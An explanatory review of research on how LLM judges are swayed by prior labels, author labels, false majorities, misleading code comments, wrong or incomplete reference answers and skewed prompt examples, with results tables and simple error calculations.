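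With the label shown, the plain judge corrected 48% fewer errors than it did without the label, the reasoning judge 39% fewer, and the warned judge 24% fewer. The ranking of the plain and reasoning prompts therefore depends on whether one counts the lost corrections or divides them by the number made without the label. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

A more direct measure is how often the judge chose the classifier's wrong category. The plain judge did so for 66% of these messages when blind, presumably because many of them seem to belong there. Showing it the category raised the share to 82%, an increase of 15.8 points. The increase was 15.3 points with reasoning and 7.7 with the warning. Reasoning made the judge better at spotting the classifier's mistakes but barely reduced the label's effect on its verdicts.

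The classifier's real mistakes also swayed the judge more than random false labels did. On messages the classifier had got right, a random false label raised the plain judge's agreement with that label by 7.3 points, about half the increase from the classifier's real mistakes. With the warning, the increase was only 0.9 points. A test that uses random wrong labels may therefore make a judge look safer than it will be when it checks another model's plausible errors.

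Without seeing the earlier label, the judge got 215 of the 441 messages in the two groups right with the plain prompt, 231 with reasoning and 229 with the warning. The small classifier it was checking got 219 right. Reasoning mostly replaced old errors with new ones, and a judge this weak has limited grounds for overruling an earlier label, even where the operator wants an independent verdict.

### Author labels and evidence before the verdict

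Labels that name a kind of author can also affect fairly strong judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) swapped the labels "human" and "LLM" between paired texts. This shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% on LitBench, a creative-writing set, and by 4% on ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations. On ELI5, an "expert" label had a stronger effect than "human".

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether a different way of judging reduces this pull. Their judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. Each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better. Two people checked 100 pairs. One called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

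The labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to traditional software that copies sentences from the source. An LLM wrote both summaries, so even the labels the researchers call true were partly false. The judges also saw the pairs without labels, with the labels flipped, and with an uninformative badge as a placebo. In the reveal-after condition, the judge decided under flipped labels, then saw the true ones.

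The researchers used three judging protocols:

- **Direct verdict:** the judge chooses a summary or a tie and briefly explains why.
- **Criterion-guided reasoning:** the prompt also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and may not change them afterwards. It then scores both summaries from the notes alone, and the totals determine the verdict.

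The main measure is label anchoring in outcomes (LAO). For each labelled condition, let a be the increase since the blind condition in the share of verdicts for the summary the label favours. Let b be the increase for the other summary and t the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. Then

LAO = a / (a + b + t),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The paper assumes that an "LLM" label favours a summary. A value of 1 means that all the increases went to the favoured summary, and 0 means that none did.

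The team also tested two stylistic cues: padding one summary with redundant text, or rewriting it in a more confident tone. The table gives the approximate LAO values across the five judges.

| Condition | Direct verdict | Criterion-guided | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.77 |
| Flipped labels | 0 | Mixed, near 1 for Qwen | Mostly near 0 |
| Placebo | 1 for three of the judges | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.63 |
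| Padding | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.00 to 0.18 |
| Confident tone | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

The criterion-guided judges did worst with the stylistic cues. Padding moved 9% to 14% of their verdicts towards the padded summary, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and at most 2% with evidence first. The figures for a confident tone are almost the same. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give the judge a reason to reward an assertive style. This explanation seems less convincing for padding, because the criteria also include conciseness.

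#### What the anchoring measure leaves out

LAO measures the direction of a change but not its size, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean strong anchoring. With evidence first, Qwen's LAO under true labels was 0.77, although the favoured summary gained only 1.0 percentage point and the other gained 0.3. Mistral's LAO with criterion-guided reasoning was 1.00, and the favoured summary gained 71 points.

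For a judge that never declares a tie, LAO can only be 0 or 1, because every verdict one summary gains is a verdict the other loses. The direct judges never declared a tie in the label tests, so changing one verdict in a thousand would have given them the same score as changing five hundred. Their LAO values for padding and tone fall between 0 and 1, which implies that they declared some ties in those tests or that the team calculated the values differently.

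The verdicts themselves are more informative. Each cell in this table shows the percentage of verdicts for summary 1, a tie and summary 2, based on the published counts averaged across the five judges.

| Protocol | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 51 / 0 / 49 | 92 / 0 / 8 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 76 / 0 / 24 |
| Criterion-guided | 14 / 76 / 9 | 79 / 14 / 7 | 78 / 14 / 8 | 58 / 16 / 26 |
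| Evidence first | 5 / 89 / 5 | 6 / 89 / 5 | 6 / 89 / 6 | 6 / 89 / 6 |

Under flipped labels, summary 1's share among the direct judges rose from 51% to 86%, although their LAO of 0 suggests that the labels had no effect. LAO counts only shifts towards summary 2 in this condition, because the flipped labels were expected to favour that summary. A judge that prefers the "LLM" label should switch its preference when the labels are swapped, but these judges moved towards summary 1 both times.

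One possible explanation is that any label strengthens a preference for the summary the prompt calls number 1. Another is that the displayed labels did not change. According to the paper's methods section, the flipped condition inverts them, but the appendix describes them as fixed, with summary 1 labelled as the LLM's. If they were fixed, the true and flipped conditions would be nearly the same experiment, and the judges may have followed the "LLM" label in both. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

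A separate problem is that the criterion-guided shift reported for Qwen under flipped labels is probably a mistake. The paper reports a shift of 0.666 towards summary 2, which the label favoured, but in its counts Qwen chose summary 2 only 42 times in 1,000, down from 104 when blind. The reported shift matches the placebo condition, where the count rose from 104 to 770.

#### Whether the criterion-guided judges reasoned first

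The paper describes criterion-guided reasoning as writing notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed prompt doesn't include instructions for either. Its output format has a verdict field followed by an explanation of two to four sentences, exactly as in the direct prompt. An ordinary model that follows this format produces its verdict before writing any reasoning.

Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against having judges reason before they decide. Naming criteria didn't protect these judges and may have made them more responsive to labels and style. The evidence-first protocol is closer to what chain-of-thought usually means, and its verdicts barely changed, with no judge's share of ties moving by more than 1.4 points under any label.

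The evidence-first protocol also adds quotations, separate scores and a fixed rule for combining them. Two paraphrases will often get the same scores on all four criteria, which produces a tie. A tie was usually the right answer on these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would have looked completely immune to labels.

A high tie rate does not fully explain the evidence-first protocol's resistance to labels. The criterion-guided judges declared ties on 76% of pairs without labels, but only 14% with them. Something in the evidence-first protocol kept the labels from breaking its ties. A better test would use pairs with a clear winner and put the favourable label on the worse summary. This would show whether the judge can resist the label and still pick the better summary.

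Another result complicates the claim that labels alone sway these judges. When both candidates were the same text under different labels, the judges declared a tie at least 97.6% of the time. The paper does not specify the protocol, but it was almost certainly not the direct one, which otherwise never produced ties. Labels may tip a verdict only when the candidates differ at least slightly in wording.

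In the reveal-after condition, judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts after learning the true labels, compared with 76% to 82% of criterion-guided verdicts and 5% to 22% of evidence-first verdicts. Some of these changes may be a reaction to the correction itself. Mistral changed 76% of its direct verdicts after the reveal, although it had favoured summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both true and flipped labels, so switching to its true-label verdicts would have changed none of them.

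Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs per judge, sampling error on a single share is at most about three percentage points, so the large shifts are not due to chance. The doubts about the labels, the order of the output and the lack of clear winners matter more than sampling error, as does the use of small, older models.

### Reasoning models under false majorities and authorities

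An early comparison of ordinary and reasoning models had a mixed result. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained to reason like R1. It also included GPT-4o. The prompt asked for only a letter, so the ordinary models could not write out their reasoning.

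The judges had to choose the better answer in four sets of 100 preference pairs, and the correct option in four sets of 100 factual questions with ten options each. The team then added either a false claim that 90% of people favoured a wrong answer, or an invented citation or expert supporting a wrong answer. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Judge | Majority, preference pairs | Majority, factual questions | Authority, preference pairs | Authority, factual questions |
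|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| Llama trained to reason | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |

The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to claimed majorities, but its results on preference pairs suggest the opposite within each model family. R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four sets, and the reasoning version of Llama lost less than the original on three of four. Both reasoning models were still vulnerable. On one set, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. GPT-4o did much better than either reasoning model, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

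R1's advantage over V3 against false authorities depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, V3 lost 27 points and R1 lost only 3. On chemistry, V3 lost 31 and R1 lost 13. The two models lost almost the same amount on history (18 for V3 and 17 for R1) and psychology (12 each). This is probably because R1 can calculate an answer and check the supposed expert's against it, but has less to check when the question is about a disputed historical cause. In a history example about the emancipation of Russia's serfs, R1 found evidence against the professor's answer and expressed uncertainty, but chose it anyway.

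The reasoning version of Llama doesn't fit this explanation well. It lost more than the original on mathematics (19 points against 12) and less on chemistry (2 against 20). The measurements are also noisy. R1's accuracy on chemistry questions without a cue was 76% in the majority experiment and 91% in the authority experiment. Wang and colleagues averaged three repeats at a temperature of 0.7, but they don't report intervals or how often verdicts changed when a question was simply repeated.

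On reasoning problems, thinking also made the small Qwen judge tested by Jayarao and colleagues more consistent when the prompt claimed that a majority favored an answer, from 84.5% to 95.5%. But the gain was just as large when the prompt included an irrelevant story, from 84.4% to 96.6%, perhaps because a judge that has worked out the answer is less likely to change its verdict whatever the prompt adds.

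The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested mostly resisted claimed majorities, but every run included an explanation before the verdict, so the results can't show whether reasoning was responsible.

#### Asking the judge to reconsider its bias

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the judge to check its reasoning for bias and correct it if necessary. In the majority experiment, this raised average accuracy from 47% to 57% on one preference set and from 50% to 58% on chemistry. A prompt with specific warnings raised accuracy on the preference set to 66% but lowered it on chemistry to 48%.

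Five solved examples raised accuracy on the preference set the most, to 74%. Four of the five judges scored at least ten points higher with the false majority than they had without any cue or examples. The published example of a false majority shows that the popular answer is wrong. If the others did the same, the judges could have learned to choose whichever answer the majority rejected, which always works when there are two answers and the majority is always wrong. A test with some correct majorities, or a blind run with the same examples, would show whether they had.

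### False claims of correctness in code

A label can also be part of the candidate. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on human-written solutions to beginners' programming problems in five languages. For each language, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect program, and removed all comments from the programs. They then added one comment at the top of each program, such as "correct code", that doesn't change what the program does.

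The judges had to analyse the program, reason through its logic and write a brief explanation before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of Python programs they accepted.

| Judge | Correct programs, no comment | Correct programs, "correct code" | Wrong programs, no comment | Wrong programs, "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.2 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 48.2 |
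| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 82.8 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 41.9 |

The comment made every judge accept more programs, both correct and wrong. With equal numbers of each, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Claude's rose by 1.6 and Llama's by 4.5, because both had been rejecting many correct programs. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could conclude that the comment was harmless or even useful, even though Llama accepted two and a half times as many wrong programs as before.

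Comments claiming that an expert had written the program and guaranteed its correctness hardly changed GPT-4o's verdicts on Python. Comments saying that a beginner had written it reduced acceptance of correct programs from 84.7% to 79.6%. False descriptions of what the program does had the largest effect on GPT-4o, reducing its acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. The judge may have relied on the description instead of the code.

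All these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, so reasoning did not make them immune to the comments. The study did not test the judges without reasoning, so it cannot show whether the comments would have done more harm in that case. In two of the published examples, the judge soundly analyzes a wrong program but still labels it "correct". Better reasoning would not have helped in those examples unless the judge also based its verdict on it.

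Moon and colleagues tried a more demanding method with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model first wrote test cases from the task description alone, so the false comment could not influence them. It then read the program, worked out what the program would do with each test, and gave a verdict. With this method, a false description lowered acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. The label "correct code" raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but it still raised acceptance of correct programs by about 8.

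The method also lowered accuracy on programs with no comment from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because the judge rejected more correct programs. The model predicted each program's output without running the code, so it could still get the output wrong, and the false comment was still in its input. Running the tests avoids both problems when the program can be run safely.

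## Wrong reference answers, solutions and examples that the judge is told to use

Operators supply reference answers, worked solutions and example verdicts for the judge to rely on, so telling the judge to ignore them would defeat their purpose. Whether the judge should follow or overrule them depends on how often they are right.

### When following a label is justified

Suppose a judge working alone is right with probability j on a two-way question, such as whether a candidate is correct, and an independent label is right with probability r. The two disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the chance that the label is the right one is

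P = r(1 − j) / [r(1 − j) + j(1 − r)].

Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and a label is right 90% of the time. The label is right and the judge wrong on 22.5% of items, and the reverse happens on 7.5%, so when they disagree, the label is correct with probability 0.225/0.30 = 0.75. A judge that follows the label will sometimes replace a right verdict with a wrong one, but it would make three times as many mistakes on these items by keeping its own verdicts. If the label is right only half the time, the two shares become 12.5% and 37.5%, the label is correct in a disagreement with probability 0.25, and following it causes more mistakes than ignoring it. Following a label therefore reduces errors only when the label is more accurate than the judge (r > j).

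The judge's reliability also varies from item to item. If it gets a simple sum right 98% of the time and the reference label is right 90% of the time, the label is correct in only about 16% of the cases where the two disagree. An ideal judge would overrule the label on the sum but defer to it on an obscure point of tax law. A single instruction to trust the reference, or to distrust it, can't produce both behaviours.

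Operators seldom know r until someone checks the reference answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. If only the other 25 count as right, r is 0.625, and when such a reference disagrees with a judge that is 75% accurate, the reference is right only 36% of the time. That figure is a little low, since some of the 15 have the right final answer. It also assumes that the references' errors and the judge's own errors are independent, which fails when the same model writes the references and judges the candidates.

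### Grading mathematics before and after solving it

Those references come from an early attempt to fix a weakness in GPT-4's judging. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misgraded elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was grading misled it. They tested three prompts on ten math questions, each with answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, making 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

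| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the question first, then grade, all in one reply | 6 of 20 |
| Grade with a solution that GPT-4 wrote in a separate call | 3 of 20 |

Telling the judge to solve the question first removed more than half the failures. But GPT-4 could see the candidates' answers while it was solving, and in many cases it made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was about to grade. The last prompt prevented this copying by having GPT-4 write the reference solution itself, without outside expertise, before it saw any candidate's answer.

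Ten questions are too few to show that a separate solution works better than solving the problem while judging, since the difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be chance. The drop from 14 is more convincing, though each question counts twice. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current judges are unlikely to fail on problems this simple.

### The judge's own answer as the reference

Two years later, *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with 11 judges from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B and 21 tasks. Each judge first answered the question in a separate call. Its answer then went into the grading prompt as the "reference answer", and the judge was not told that it had written it. This setup was compared with a chain-of-thought prompt that told the judge to solve the question step by step before grading. The candidate answers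 came from three weaker models.

With the chain-of-thought prompt, the judges were too generous. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of candidates they called correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points above the share that really were. They did badly even on wrong candidates to questions they had answered correctly themselves, with scores between 0.46 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Supplying the judge's own answer raised these scores to between 0.78 and 0.97. (The paper calls them F1 scores, but its formula for F1 doesn't work for a group with no correct candidates, so they may measure something slightly different.)

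When the judge's own answer was wrong, it graded worse because it marked down correct candidate answers that disagreed with it. Across all of MMLU Pro, the method beat chain-of-thought only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

A simplified calculation shows why there is a threshold at all. Suppose the judge accepts a candidate exactly when it matches the judge's own answer. Let a be the judge's accuracy on the questions, c the share of candidates that are correct, and m the chance that a wrong candidate makes the same mistake as a wrong judge. If the judge's errors are independent of whether the candidate is correct, the share of right verdicts is

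a + (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − m).

A judge with the right answer always grades correctly, but a judge with a wrong answer grades correctly only when the candidate gives a different wrong answer. Suppose 60% of candidates are correct (c = 0.6) and a wrong candidate matches the judge's wrong answer 30% of the time (m = 0.3). A judge that solves 80% of the questions then gives the right verdict 86% of the time. A judge that solves 40% is right 57% of the time, which is worse than the 60% it would get by accepting every candidate.

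Lin and colleagues also calculated the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and judging a candidate's answer to it correctly, controlling for whether the candidate was right. With chain-of-thought, 25 of 33 correlations were below 0.3, but when the judge used its own answer as the reference, 22 of 33 were above 0.5. Operators who use this second method can therefore choose a judge by how well it answers questions in the relevant subject, which is usually easier to measure than how well it grades.

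The highest correlations come from a different kind of task and are less encouraging. For the writing questions from MT-Bench, the judge checked another model's choice between two chatbot replies, and its "answer" was its own earlier choice. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from 0.44 to 0.93. A correlation that high suggests that the judge mostly compared the two choices and kept its own. Doing so on a question of taste repeats the first verdict without reviewing it, and an earlier grade in the prompt can have a similar effect.

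### Solutions that are wrong

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much damage wrong references do. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, and the team added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, five of which also served as judges. The judges could reason before giving a verdict, and each verdict was the majority of five samples.

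The team compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. To make the wrong references, people edited the expert solutions to reach a different final answer in the same style. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the human experts when marking one answer at a time.

| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by experts | 0.61 |
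| None | 0.46 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The uncertainty on each figure is 0.06 to 0.08, so an unrelated reference did no clear harm. Judges did much worse with a wrong reference that looked right than with no reference, mostly because they rejected correct answers. This happened even though the judges used reasoning and voting. There was no run without these methods, so it is unclear whether they reduced the harm.

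A judge that always followed the reference would have done even worse. Correct answers rarely match a wrong reference, so it would have rejected almost everything, and its kappa would have been close to zero. The judges scored higher partly through carelessness, since they accepted most of the remaining answers by falsely claiming that these agreed with the reference. In some cases, though, a judge recognized that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly despite it.

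The same study supports Lin and colleagues' warning about judges that supply their own references. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, using its own solution as a reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not. An expert's solution raised kappa to 0.83 on the questions it could not answer. All five judges did better with their own solutions on questions they could answer. On the others, four did worse and one stayed the same, although several of these differences are within the margin of error. When judges marked single answers, their own solutions had mixed effects.

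Krumdick and colleagues advise operators to verify every reference. The figures for GPT-4o's checked solutions suggest that an expert can do this by reviewing a model's drafts, which takes less work than writing solutions from scratch.

### References that contradict what the judge knows

Judges can also fail in the opposite way, by not following the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 short-answer factual questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. They made a false version of each reference and wrote two candidate sentences, one with the true answer and one with the false answer. Thirteen judges graded both candidates against both references at temperature zero. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right if it follows from the supplied reference, whether or not that reference is true.

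Some of the false reference answers were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. GPT-5 wrote the others to be plausible. The team kept only false answers that the judges considered wrong.

On SciQ, which covers basic science, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true references to 49.8% with random false ones, and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible false ones. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on any dataset. The drop almost disappeared in a separate test where the replacement reference matched what the judge already believed, so it was caused by the conflict with the judge's knowledge, not by the task of comparing two answers.

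Lee and colleagues conclude that judges put their own knowledge ahead of the reference, but their detailed results suggest a less uniform pattern. The table shows results, in percent, for selected judges on SciQ with random false references.

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the false reference | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 94.4 | 74.6 |
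| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 |

A judge that relied only on the reference would score 100 in both columns, and one that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0 in both. GPT-4o rejected the true answer for contradicting the reference and the false answer for contradicting the facts, as if a candidate had to agree with both. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B usually accepted a candidate that agreed with either.

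Thinking versions of Qwen lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, and the larger model benefited more. On SciQ with random references, the thinking version of the 30B model lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. For the 4B model, the losses were 40 and 44 points. The thinking and ordinary versions are separate releases, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

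#### What reasoning and other prompts changed

The team then tried four other prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judge lost when a false reference replaced the true one.| Dataset and type of false reference | Standard prompt | "Use only the reference" | Solved examples with swapped references | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
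| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

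An explicit instruction helped everywhere, but most of the loss remained. Solved examples did little. Reasoning brought GPT-4o closer to the reference when the false answer was plausible, but moved it further away on three of the four datasets when the answer was absurd. The loss grew only slightly on two of those three, but on SciQ it grew a lot and the kind of error changed. With a loss of 66 points, GPT-4o was right at most 34% of the time, while rejecting every candidate would have scored 50%. So it must have failed to reject at least 32% of the true answers, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt. With reasoning, GPT-4o was grading more by its own knowledge alone.

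Voting changed these results only slightly. It usually strengthened the judge's existing tendency, as one would expect from sampling the same prompt again.

Lee and colleagues read 50 rationales from cases where GPT-4o followed a random false reference under the standard prompt but departed from it when it reasoned. In one, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate answer name Bing Russell, an American actor. GPT-4o judged the reference mistaken, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and marked the candidate answer incorrect. It overrode the reference this way in all 50 rationales, but the researchers chose cases in which the verdict had changed, so this doesn't show how common overriding is.

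Many operators would want that verdict. By the earlier calculation, a reference that names an actor in place of a tiger has a reliability near zero, and a judge with accurate knowledge of the book should overrule it. The bigger problem is that the judge outputs only "incorrect", so the operator doesn't learn that the reference is wrong. Overruling does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example when a championship has a new winner. The FreshQA results are mildly reassuring here, because the losses were smallest for questions whose answers change quickly. Judges are probably less confident about such facts and follow the reference more often.

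#### Why judges follow some wrong references and reject others

Krumdick and colleagues' judges rejected correct answers because they followed wrong references, while Lee and colleagues' judges departed from false ones. These findings conflict partly because the two groups score judges differently. Lee and colleagues count rejecting a true answer as a success if the reference contradicts it, while Krumdick and colleagues count it as a failure. With plausible false references on NQ-Open, GPT-4o rejected 96.6% of the true answers and GPT-5 rejected 97.0%. If an answer key contains a believable mistake, a good judge will probably fail nearly every candidate that answers that question correctly.

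Some references are also easier to doubt than others. An edited solution to a hard accounting problem looks sound until somebody checks each step, whereas most models know enough basic science to spot a random substitute. This also fits the prompt experiment, where reasoning seems to help a judge notice an absurd reference but makes it more willing to follow a plausible one. GPT-4o already rejected nearly all true answers that contradicted a plausible reference, so most of its improvement under reasoning probably came from accepting more false answers that matched. That is worse for an operator who wants protection against mistakes in the answer key, since such mistakes are usually plausible.

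### References that are correct but incomplete

A reference can mislead a judge even when it contains no errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (August 2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked as incorrect but human annotators judged factually correct. Judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, yes-or-no grading against the references produced 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch needed to be checked against a second source.

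Open-ended tasks make this problem worse, because no reference can list every acceptable answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article increased its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that increase. A judge given only the reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge given neither text. Presumably the judges treated any difference from the reference as a fault, even though two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

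Giving the judge the wrong source document does more obvious damage. When Kumar and colleagues gave it a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Software that retrieves documents for a judge can supply the wrong one without anyone noticing.

### Examples with skewed verdicts

Example verdicts in a prompt are about answers other than the ones being judged, so a set of them can mislead the judge even when every verdict is correct. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples, which raised how often it kept the same verdict after the two answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%. The longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and the team left the examples out of its main experiments.

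In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied how the mix of verdicts in a judge's prompt examples affects its judgments. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared a model's answer to a question about a video with a reference answer and said yes or no. Its prompt contained four examples. Two sets of examples had two "yes" and two "no" verdicts, one had three "yes" and one "no", and one had one "yes" and three "no". To isolate the effect on the judge, the researchers had it grade the same answers with each set, using 200 items from each of the NExT-QA and MSVD-QA benchmarks, and compared its verdicts with a human consensus.

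| Verdicts in the examples | Accepted, NExT-QA (humans 56.5%) | Wrong acceptances / wrong rejections | Accepted, MSVD-QA (humans 63.5%) | Wrong acceptances / wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

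The set with three "yes" examples pushed acceptance 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. On the full benchmarks, it raised the video model's measured accuracy by 26.8 and 15.6 points over the average of the other sets, although the model had not improved. Skewing the examples towards "no" did not cause a matching fall. An operator who picks examples by collecting good answers will mostly collect "yes" verdicts, which are the ones that inflate the scores.

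Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "yes" examples reinforce that tendency and "no" examples must first overcome it. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases. The researchers did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have tested the explanation.

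The main result also comes from only one skewed set in each direction and one small judge, and the "yes" set had a different mixture of question types. Prompts with a single example offer some independent support. Measured accuracy was higher with a "yes" example than with a "no" example, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA, and one of the "yes" sets had the usual mixture of question types.

Balancing the examples kept the overall acceptance rate within 2.5 points of the human rate, but it did not make individual verdicts reliable. With the first balanced set, 82 of the 200 NExT-QA verdicts were wrong, compared with 73 for the skewed set. The acceptance rate stayed close to the human rate because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. That helps an operator who uses the judge to estimate an average, but not someone whose answer is wrongly rejected.

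### Averaging over different prompts

The choice of examples matters even apart from their verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues tested five examples on NExT-QA, one at a time. Measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71%, compared with 55% when the prompt contained no example. If they had tested only the first example they drew, they would have measured a gain of 16 points. The average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance.

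Repeating the first prompt would never have revealed this. The error of a judge's average score has up to three parts: a bias B that every version of the prompt shares, a deviation that belongs to one version, and random variation between samples. If the deviations have variance D, the random variation has variance S, and an operator divides n calls equally among K independently chosen versions, the expected squared error is

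B² + D/K + S/n.

Sending one prompt n times leaves K at 1, so only the last term shrinks. Splitting the same number of calls among several versions of the prompt also shrinks the middle term, because an example that makes the judge too lenient can offset one that makes it too strict. In this experiment the five results had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and their average has a standard error of about 3.0. The team ran the models without random sampling, so repeating one prompt would have returned the same number each time and would not have reduced the 6.8-point standard deviation.

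Averaging across sets works only if their deviations point in different directions. On NExT-QA, averaging the set skewed towards "yes" with the one skewed towards "no" gives an acceptance rate of 72.0%, which is 15.5 points above the human rate, because only one of the two skews had an effect. The operator needs to balance the verdicts within each set before averaging across sets.

Rewording the prompt doesn't help either if every version contains the same wrong reference, because the error stays the same. The operator has to vary the reference itself. If three references for a question are each right 90% of the time and err independently, at least two of them are right about 97% of the time. Three solutions from one model will often repeat the same mistake, so they offer less protection than solutions from different models or people.

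## Why the written rationale can follow the label, and how to check

Asking a judge to reason first stops it from writing a rationale to defend a verdict it has already given, but the rationale can still favour the label. The label is in the prompt before the judge starts reasoning, so it can influence which facts the judge picks out and how much weight it gives each fault. The judge then generates its verdict from a text that includes both the label and reasoning the label may have influenced.

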